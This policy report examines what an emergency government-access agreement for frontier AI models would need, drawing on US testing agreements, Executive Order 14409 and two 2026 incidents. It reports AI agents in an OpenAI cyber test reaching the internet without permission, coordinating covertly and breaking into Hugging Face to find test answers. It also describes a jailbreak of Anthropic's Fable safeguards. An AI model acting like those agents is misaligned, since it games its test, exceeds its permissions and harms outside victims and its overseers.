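# Emergency government access to frontier AI models: what an agreement would need to specify

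## What today's voluntary testing agreements provide, and what they leave open

An emergency access protocol is a set of terms, agreed in advance, under which the company that trains and runs an advanced AI model gives a government rapid access to it during a crisis. As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to have published one. There are a few voluntary agreements for routine testing, mostly before a model goes on sale, and a US executive order set up a second voluntary channel. Anyone drafting emergency terms will start from these arrangements, because they already provide staff, secure facilities and an established practice of sharing models with governments.

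### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Most leading American developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, which lets customers send requests and get answers. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

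Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. These measures also make it harder to test what the model can do. If an official asks for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses, the official learns that the model refuses but almost nothing about the chemistry it knows. That knowledge matters if a criminal finds a way around the refusal or a spy steals the weights. Developers therefore also prepare reduced-safeguard versions, with some or all of the protections removed. These versions give a more accurate measure of the model's abilities, but they are more dangerous to keep than the product on sale because they have fewer protections against misuse.

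### How a government tests a model

In the United States, each testing agreement is between a single developer and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The tests concern national security risks such as offensive hacking and help with building biological or nuclear weapons, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

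The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is useful when the test questions are secret. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. Developers also receive the results and may then fix what the testers found. For example, after CAISI and its British counterpart looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, both companies published accounts of the improvements they had made (NIST, 2025).

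NIST's announcement does not make clear whether CAISI sends requests to models running on the developers' own machines or has the weights copied onto government machines, or whether this differs between developers. Copying the weights hands over far more and is much harder to reverse.

### From two agreements to five

The arrangement dates from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* explained that the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments sixteen companies had already made under the Biden administration, because they let officials review the models themselves. The institute would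 get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release".

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary testing agreements. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

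That figure is the best public evidence that the routine channel works, but NIST did not break it down by developer, give a typical duration, or indicate how often a developer had declined something that CAISI wanted. The duration would be the most useful of these for emergency planning, because a channel that delivers a model in three weeks may not be able to deliver one in six hours.

NIST wrote that the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", which on its face refers to technical progress, such as new kinds of model and new tests to suit them, rather than to emergencies. The provision for assessment after release seems more likely to help in an emergency, since it could cover a model already on sale that has been used in an attack. Whether it does depends on the wording, and neither CAISI nor the five developers appear to have released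 the text of any agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, observed that the two 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

The centre itself has been unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, as CyberScoop reported. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The agreements predate the change, and CAISI remains the more familiar name. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally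 to a White House office. The contact point in an emergency protocol should therefore be a duty desk with a permanent number, because a named official may leave. The protocol should also state whose instruction counts, because a request that arrives from CAISI may have originated elsewhere.

Britain's equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models by arrangement with their developers. It has a memorandum with its American counterpart to develop a common approach to testing, and from 2024 the two planned to work together on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI publishes some of its findings, including a report from the summer of 2026 that warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models on a scale not seen before. A developer with a serious incident could therefore expect to hear from two governments that already know its models, and nothing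 public establishes which it should serve first.

### Executive Order 14409

The second American channel opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns cyber defence, but Section 3 deals with frontier models, and anyone drafting an emergency access agreement needs its details.

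Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, its signals-intelligence arm) and the Department of Homeland Security to build a classified benchmarking process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold depends only on cyber capability, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had mediocre hacking skills would fall outside the definition, even though CAISI tests for biological risks under its own agreements.

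The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science and technology adviser, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) then calls for a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers could also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

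The order's 30-day period runs before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", who receive it before the public does. Press accounts often describe the period as a window before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Because the timetable depends on a planned release, it doesn't cover a model that causes trouble inside the developer's own test environment before anyone has set a launch date, or one that has been on sale for a year.

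The order says access must come with protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it doesn't specify what any of them should require. The protection covering use is the easiest to overlook and may be the most important, since it can limit what officials do with a model once they have it.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This disclaimer doesn't limit any powers agencies already hold under other laws, which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked after it volunteered a model would have to seek a remedy under a contract or a statute.

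The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers may decline to take part in such a scheme, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger. It also noted that model details and threat data become a target for attackers once they are gathered in federal systems. All four concerns are greater in an emergency, when the review is shortest and the material is most sensitive.

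It is also unclear who is in charge. In May NIST announced that CAISI was industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. Section 3 of the order, issued a month later, gives the Commerce Department (acting through NIST) only a consulting role. Horizon Launchpad's guide to the offices involved, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, warns that power in the White House is somewhat informal and can shift quickly. In an August article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026) reported that the administration had put no single department or official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together. Working out who is in charge is a nuisance in a month-long review, but in a crisis it could take up the first several hours.

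### The framework nobody outside can read

The deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official defended withholding the details by saying that not everything unclassified needs to be broadcast. On 4 August, a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the text in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described that text as the current draft but could not establish whether it was final.

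A few details of the framework have leaked. Gao reported that it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and that officials had told the companies they would leave open-weight models alone for now. On the same day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models. This boundary matters less for an emergency protocol than it seems, because a government can download any open-weight model it needs. It would still lack the developer's logs and expertise.

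Developers were sharing models with the government before the framework existed. Forlini noted that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the 9 July launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the framework as unclassified and notes that the government has named no statute as the framework's basis. The first batch of documents, 132 pages in all, arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out.

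On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI labs, written between June and September, identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the same refusal. As of early November 2026, the framework remained secret, although more than two dozen organisations on the left and right had asked for its publication.

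The government's grounds for withholding the seven pages include Exemption 1 of the Act, which protects classified national-security information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless part of the text is classified or became so later. The seven pages have to cover designation, access, half a dozen kinds of protection and the choice of partners, which leaves little room for an emergency procedure, though an annex could contain one. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not make the CAISI agreements public, because the group narrowed its request to the framework, its legal authority, its trusted partners and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched under section 2 of the order.

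### Examining a model, using it and restricting it

In public debates about government "access" to AI, people tend to conflate three powers that have different purposes and legal bases. Suppose intruders are using a frontier model to break into hospital networks.

Officials may want examination access, which would let them test a reduced-safeguard version of the model to see which attacks it can carry out, and read the records of the intruders' sessions to see what it has already done. The CAISI agreements provide for the testing part, and the 30-day window in section 3(b) appears to serve the same purpose.

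Officials may also want operational access, which means using the model to respond to the emergency. The model that finds holes in hospital software for the intruders could also find them for the defenders to patch. Other documents cover this kind of access. Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

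Purchase contracts set the detailed terms of operational access. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that many of the reported defence deals seem to be "Other Transaction" agreements, which sit outside the government's main procurement rules. In these deals, the parties themselves negotiate the limits on use and how to settle disputes about them. A developer that contracts directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model reaches the military inside another contractor's product. An official who wants to put a model to a new use in an emergency would therefore first have to find the right contract.

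Finally, officials may want to issue a restriction order, which limits, suspends or shuts down a model, as the Commerce Department's export-control directive to Anthropic did in June 2026. Such an order can end the intruders' access, but it doesn't let officials examine how the model works or find out what the intruders did with it. A badly drafted order could also cut off the defenders using the same model to patch the hospitals.

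A protocol that promises "access" without defining it could cover examining a model, using it in operations or restricting it, and each raises different concerns. Examination gives officials trade secrets and a dangerous version of the model. Operational use raises the question of what the government does with the model and to whom, and restriction makes the developer lose customers. A company might accept examination but object to operational use. If the terms do not separate the two, the government could use a reduced-safeguard version supplied for a test in a live operation, and the developer would have no clause to cite in objecting.

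### The terms an emergency would need

Some of what follows may exist in the unpublished texts. None of it is public.

Today's arrangements don't specify an event that would trigger emergency access. Routine testing begins when a developer has a new model to show, and the NSA director's designation classifies a model by its general ability. Nobody has published a list of events, such as a theft of weights or an attack in progress, that would entitle the government to make an urgent request, or named the official who decides whether one has occurred.

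The only time limit in the public documents is 30 days, which is how long the government may examine a model. They set no deadline for the developer to provide access, which matters more in an emergency. Someone at the company has to answer the phone, verify the caller's identity, and open a secure connection or transfer a very large file. If a version of the model with reduced safeguards does not already exist, someone has to make it.

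The level of access is also unsettled. There is precedent for giving officials versions of models with reduced safeguards, which CAISI often receives. It is unknown whether officials could also demand usage logs, internal incident reports or the weights themselves, and who would choose between these.

On paper, companies have no duty to comply, since both channels are voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the system is one of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. She is probably right about the pressure, given what happened in June. But a company's lawyers still don't know what it must hand over in an emergency, and officials can't be sure they will receive what they need.

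The published terms also leave open when emergency access would end. The 30-day limit applies to reviews before release, and no published term governs access that begins with an incident. A developer that sent a reduced-safeguard version to a government laboratory during an attack would want to know when officials must delete it, who confirms the deletion, and whether a second emergency a month later would restart the access period.

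## Two emergencies in 2026 that had no agreed procedure

In the summer of 2026, the US government and two AI developers had to improvise responses to two emergencies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and the company switched the models off for everyone. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

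### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The US government knew about the launch in advance. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that US officials, UK AISI and private firms spent weeks before the release trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

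The two sides disagree about whether officials also approved the launch. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that the government had not objected. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. But the order was a week old at launch, and the administration did not finish the voluntary framework until August, so it is hard to see what procedure the company could have followed.

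Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before Fable's launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute earlier in the year in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, Anthropic insisted on exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. A few weeks before the launch, officials asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company that had access to Mythos and that they suspected of Chinese ties. Anthropic did so, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

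A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found it and promptly told the company. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. Anthropic and the Treasury both knew of the flaw by Thursday night, but they had heard about it separately and had no arrangement for comparing their information.

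Accounts differ on what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue.

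The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Its legal basis was export control law, but lawyers dispute whether that law covers a model running on American servers. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties but gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all users.

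Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., so the shutdown took a little over four and a half hours from the letter. That figure is useful for setting deadlines, although switching a model off is simpler than preparing a special version for officials to test.

### Two accounts of the flaw

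Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets this phrase beside Anthropic's much milder description. Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this suspicion was part of the reason for the order, but Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their conversations. If the suspicion did contribute to the order, Anthropic spent Friday answering only part of the government's complaint.

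By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later retested the finding, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Unlike the company's statement of 12 June, the post also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

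These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow point of what the jailbreak exposed.

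But one official also told Axios that officials did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable's safeguards is serious because of the model behind them, even if the first thing anyone used the flaw to obtain was trivial. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. The two sides disagreed partly about which standard to apply, and more testing of Amazon's prompts would not have settled that.

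It is also unclear who in government did the testing. Jeffrey Kessler is the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

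Kessler's answer identifies the office whose job is to assess models, but it does not establish that CAISI tried Amazon's technique before the letter went out. CAISI would have had only about a day to do so. CAISI has tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Nothing public shows whether CAISI already held that view of the original safeguards on 12 June, or whether anyone had asked CAISI.

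On 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter objecting to the order. It was addressed to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The letter had nearly 80 signatories according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and nearly 150 two days later according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. They asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open and scientific process for assessing such risks.

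### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. It also ended a two-week ban on use by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

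The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic turned Fable back on for users on 1 July. Press reports give both dates as the end of the episode.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of blocking more harmless coding work. The company also made four commitments:

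- to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the evaluators;
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because an executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement four weeks earlier.

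Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's main argument on 12 June was based on the first criterion.

Officials already had access to Fable in this case, since they had helped test it before the launch and it was on sale to anyone. The lack of an agreed step between leaving the model alone and shutting it off did the most damage. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A short pause, with terms agreed in advance and a guaranteed end, might have been easier for Amodei to accept than an open-ended withdrawal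 demanded within 90 minutes. It would also have given CAISI a day or two to run Amazon's prompts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July case began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, on reduced-safeguard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with software tools. Some of them got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as actions that no human directed.

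The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and, for the last entry, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for one another on an internal service and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
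| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the same kind of behaviour in an ExploitGym run; they advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI repairs it and resumes cyber tests | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder it cannot identify |
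| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI system | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows the source |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests; the two companies compare stolen credentials and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
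| 23 July | A White House official confirms that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has had a briefing | The White House, by this date at the latest |

The entry for 17 July is the most important for anyone drafting a protocol because it shows that, four days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI was asking whether it was one of the victims. If a protocol had required developers to call the government once they knew that their model had caused an incident, OpenAI would have called on 20 July. A duty to report any model that reaches the internet without permission could have prompted a call in late May. OpenAI concluded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

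OpenAI's first announcement left some of this out. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and gone public. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Investigations often uncover facts gradually, so these omissions need not suggest bad faith, but a government relying on the first report would have had an incomplete picture. A protocol should therefore require updates at fixed intervals as well as a first notice.

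When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, the safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Noqta, a small site, the staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work, but only after the two companies had made the connection. An emergency protocol could cover this kind of operational access for victims as well as officials.

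### What officials and outside investigators saw

The government probably heard about the attack from the victim first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The date when OpenAI first told officials does not appear to be public, and it is missing from the timeline OpenAI published in August. The FBI had a report of an attack by an unidentified AI system, but there is no public sign that it asked CAISI whether the behaviour resembled that of any model CAISI had tested.

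No one has reported that officials examined the research model or its logs. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 would not have covered the model, since OpenAI had no plan to release it. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI may or may not cover internal models.

OpenAI and outsiders it chose carried out the assessment. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings on the intrusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined why the models behaved as they did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

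Their version runs to 91 pages against OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This is far more than any government body is known to have received, and it suggests that a small team can learn a lot in six days if the developer cooperates. But the study covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research. That leaves out the first warnings in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The two organisations published on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a study of this kind but much too slow for someone deciding whether other models are about to do the same.

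The evidence had to be protected. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives by 23 July and stopped all use of that model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Government examiners who arrived on 20 July would have had two requests in tension with each other, to stop every copy and to keep one they could study. OpenAI did both, but it had not promised anyone that it would.

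### Where agreed terms would not have helped

A protocol could have given Anthropic the government's evidence sooner, but it could not have made the two sides agree on whether a minor weakness in a very capable model is an emergency. The proposed severity scale would help only if officials also accepted it, and they might reasonably give more weight to the model's hidden abilities than a scale drafted by developers does.

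It would have done even less to reduce the distrust. "They screwed us", an administration official told Axios, which also reported that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". An outside assessor whom one side picks during a dispute will not persuade the other. Agreeing on the assessor beforehand would make the findings more persuasive, but a government that believes a company is acting in bad faith may still ignore them.

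The government can also bypass a voluntary protocol. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the executive order. Unless officials promise to try the protocol first, a developer could follow every step and still receive a letter at 5:21 on a Friday. Even a signed promise might not hold if senior officials are competing for control. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Bessent and Cairncross in the week after the order.

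In OpenAI's case, the main obstacle was that the people who saw the warning signs did not think they were serious. If a protocol had told staff to report "serious" incidents, the responders on 27 June would probably have reported nothing. Clear descriptions of reportable events would help, as would a default of stopping when in doubt, although no protocol will start if nobody notices the event. OpenAI has since adopted such a default for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

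Other failures had more practical remedies. The clauses below are illustrations, and none comes from a published agreement.

| Failure | Clause that would have addressed it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic received a deadline and an order, but only verbal evidence of the flaw | Officials hand over the evidence in writing, including the prompts, at activation |
| No public record shows that CAISI tested Amazon's technique before the order | A named assessor reports within a fixed number of hours, before any restriction order unless harm is imminent |
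| A dispute over one jailbreak ended in a worldwide shutdown | Officials try a block on the technique or a short pause first |
| The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models | Staff working on the repair keep their access |
| OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the break-in | The developer reports listed events, whether or not anyone has judged them serious |
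| The victim went to the FBI while OpenAI did not know that its models were involved | One duty desk receives reports from victims and developers and compares them |
| Safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators | Developers give verified victims operational access within hours |
| The outside investigation left out the first warnings | The developer preserves the model and its logs, and examination access reaches back to the first sign of trouble |

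## How other fields arrange private help before an emergency

In some industries, companies have already agreed with a government or an international body on how they will help in a crisis. US airlines pledge aircraft to the military, medical suppliers have an agreement that lets them coordinate during a pandemic, and vaccine makers promise part of their output in return for virus samples. An AI developer and a government could borrow many of these terms. But airlines get their aircraft back when the crisis ends, whereas a government might keep its copy of a model. A government might also seek access to a model because the model caused the emergency, a situation the airline agreements don't have to cover.

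### Aircraft on call

When the Korean War began in 1950, the US military had 295 transport aircraft but could spare only 100 for the Pacific. It turned to the airlines, but slow contract talks delayed their help. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993) traces the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) to that delay. Under the programme, which dates from 1951–52, airlines pledge a set number of aircraft, with crews, that the military can call on when its own transports run short. Joining is voluntary, but airlines that join sign a contract requiring them to answer a call-up.

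The fleet has three stages, each of which includes the aircraft in the stage before. The deadlines in the table come from *Military Readiness* (2002) and the numbers of aircraft from *Military Airlift* (2013), both by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

| Stage | Kind of crisis | Deadline in 2002 | Aircraft, April 2013 | Activations up to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional crisis | 24 hours | 64 | 1990–91, 2003, 2021 |
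| II | Major war without full national mobilisation | 24 hours | 308 | 1991, in part |
| III | Several wars at once, or national mobilisation | 48 hours | 554 | None |

These are the deadlines people usually quote, but they have changed. In July 2014 the U.S. Air Force's public fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* still gave a range of 24 to 48 hours. By August 2021 the Air Force was giving 24, 48 or 72 hours, depending on the stage.

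Descriptions of the programme also differ on when an airline's response time starts. GAO counted from activation, while Chenoweth and the 2014 fact sheet counted from when the military assigns an airline a mission. These starting points could be a day or more apart. An AI protocol would also need to specify when a developer's response time starts, because a developer can't prepare a model for testing until it knows what officials want to test.

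The commander of US Transportation Command activates any stage, in whole or in part, with the defence secretary's approval. The military then decides where the aircraft go, but the airlines continue to fly, fuel and maintain them. This division of labour would suit examination access to a model. Officials could choose the tests while the developer ran the model on its own servers, so the weights would not have to move.

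Airlines stand by in return for access to the military's ordinary passenger and cargo business, not for a payment. The Pentagon allocates this business by points. An aircraft earns points for its range, payload and how heavily an airline can use it, and airlines that accept a greater risk of activation get a bonus. According to GAO's 2013 report, members had earned nearly $30 billion from this peacetime work since 2001. During an activation, the military pays for flights at rates set beforehand.

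In return, by 2021 an airline in the international part of the fleet had to commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft and provide four flight-deck crews for each. Crew members who belong to the National Guard or the reserves don't count towards the four, since their units might call them up in the same crisis. A developer's promise of staff has a similar weakness, because the engineers who know a model best will be busy containing the incident.

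Peacetime business becomes a weaker incentive when there is less of it. In 2013 the Pentagon expected its need for airlift to fall by about two thirds, and some airlines told GAO that they would reconsider their membership in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet if revenue dropped too far. For AI, contract disputes are a further risk. If emergency access had been a condition of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, their dispute over military use could have ended that access too.

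### What happened when the military called

Nobody activated the fleet for almost four decades. GAO's *Emergency Airlift* (1986) found it uncertain whether the airlines could meet the military's needs, partly because tests and exercises had been very limited. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, airlines began by volunteering aircraft. On 11 August the military warned them to prepare for a call-up, and on 17 August it activated stage I, which brought in about 40 aircraft. It activated stage II in January 1991 without warning.

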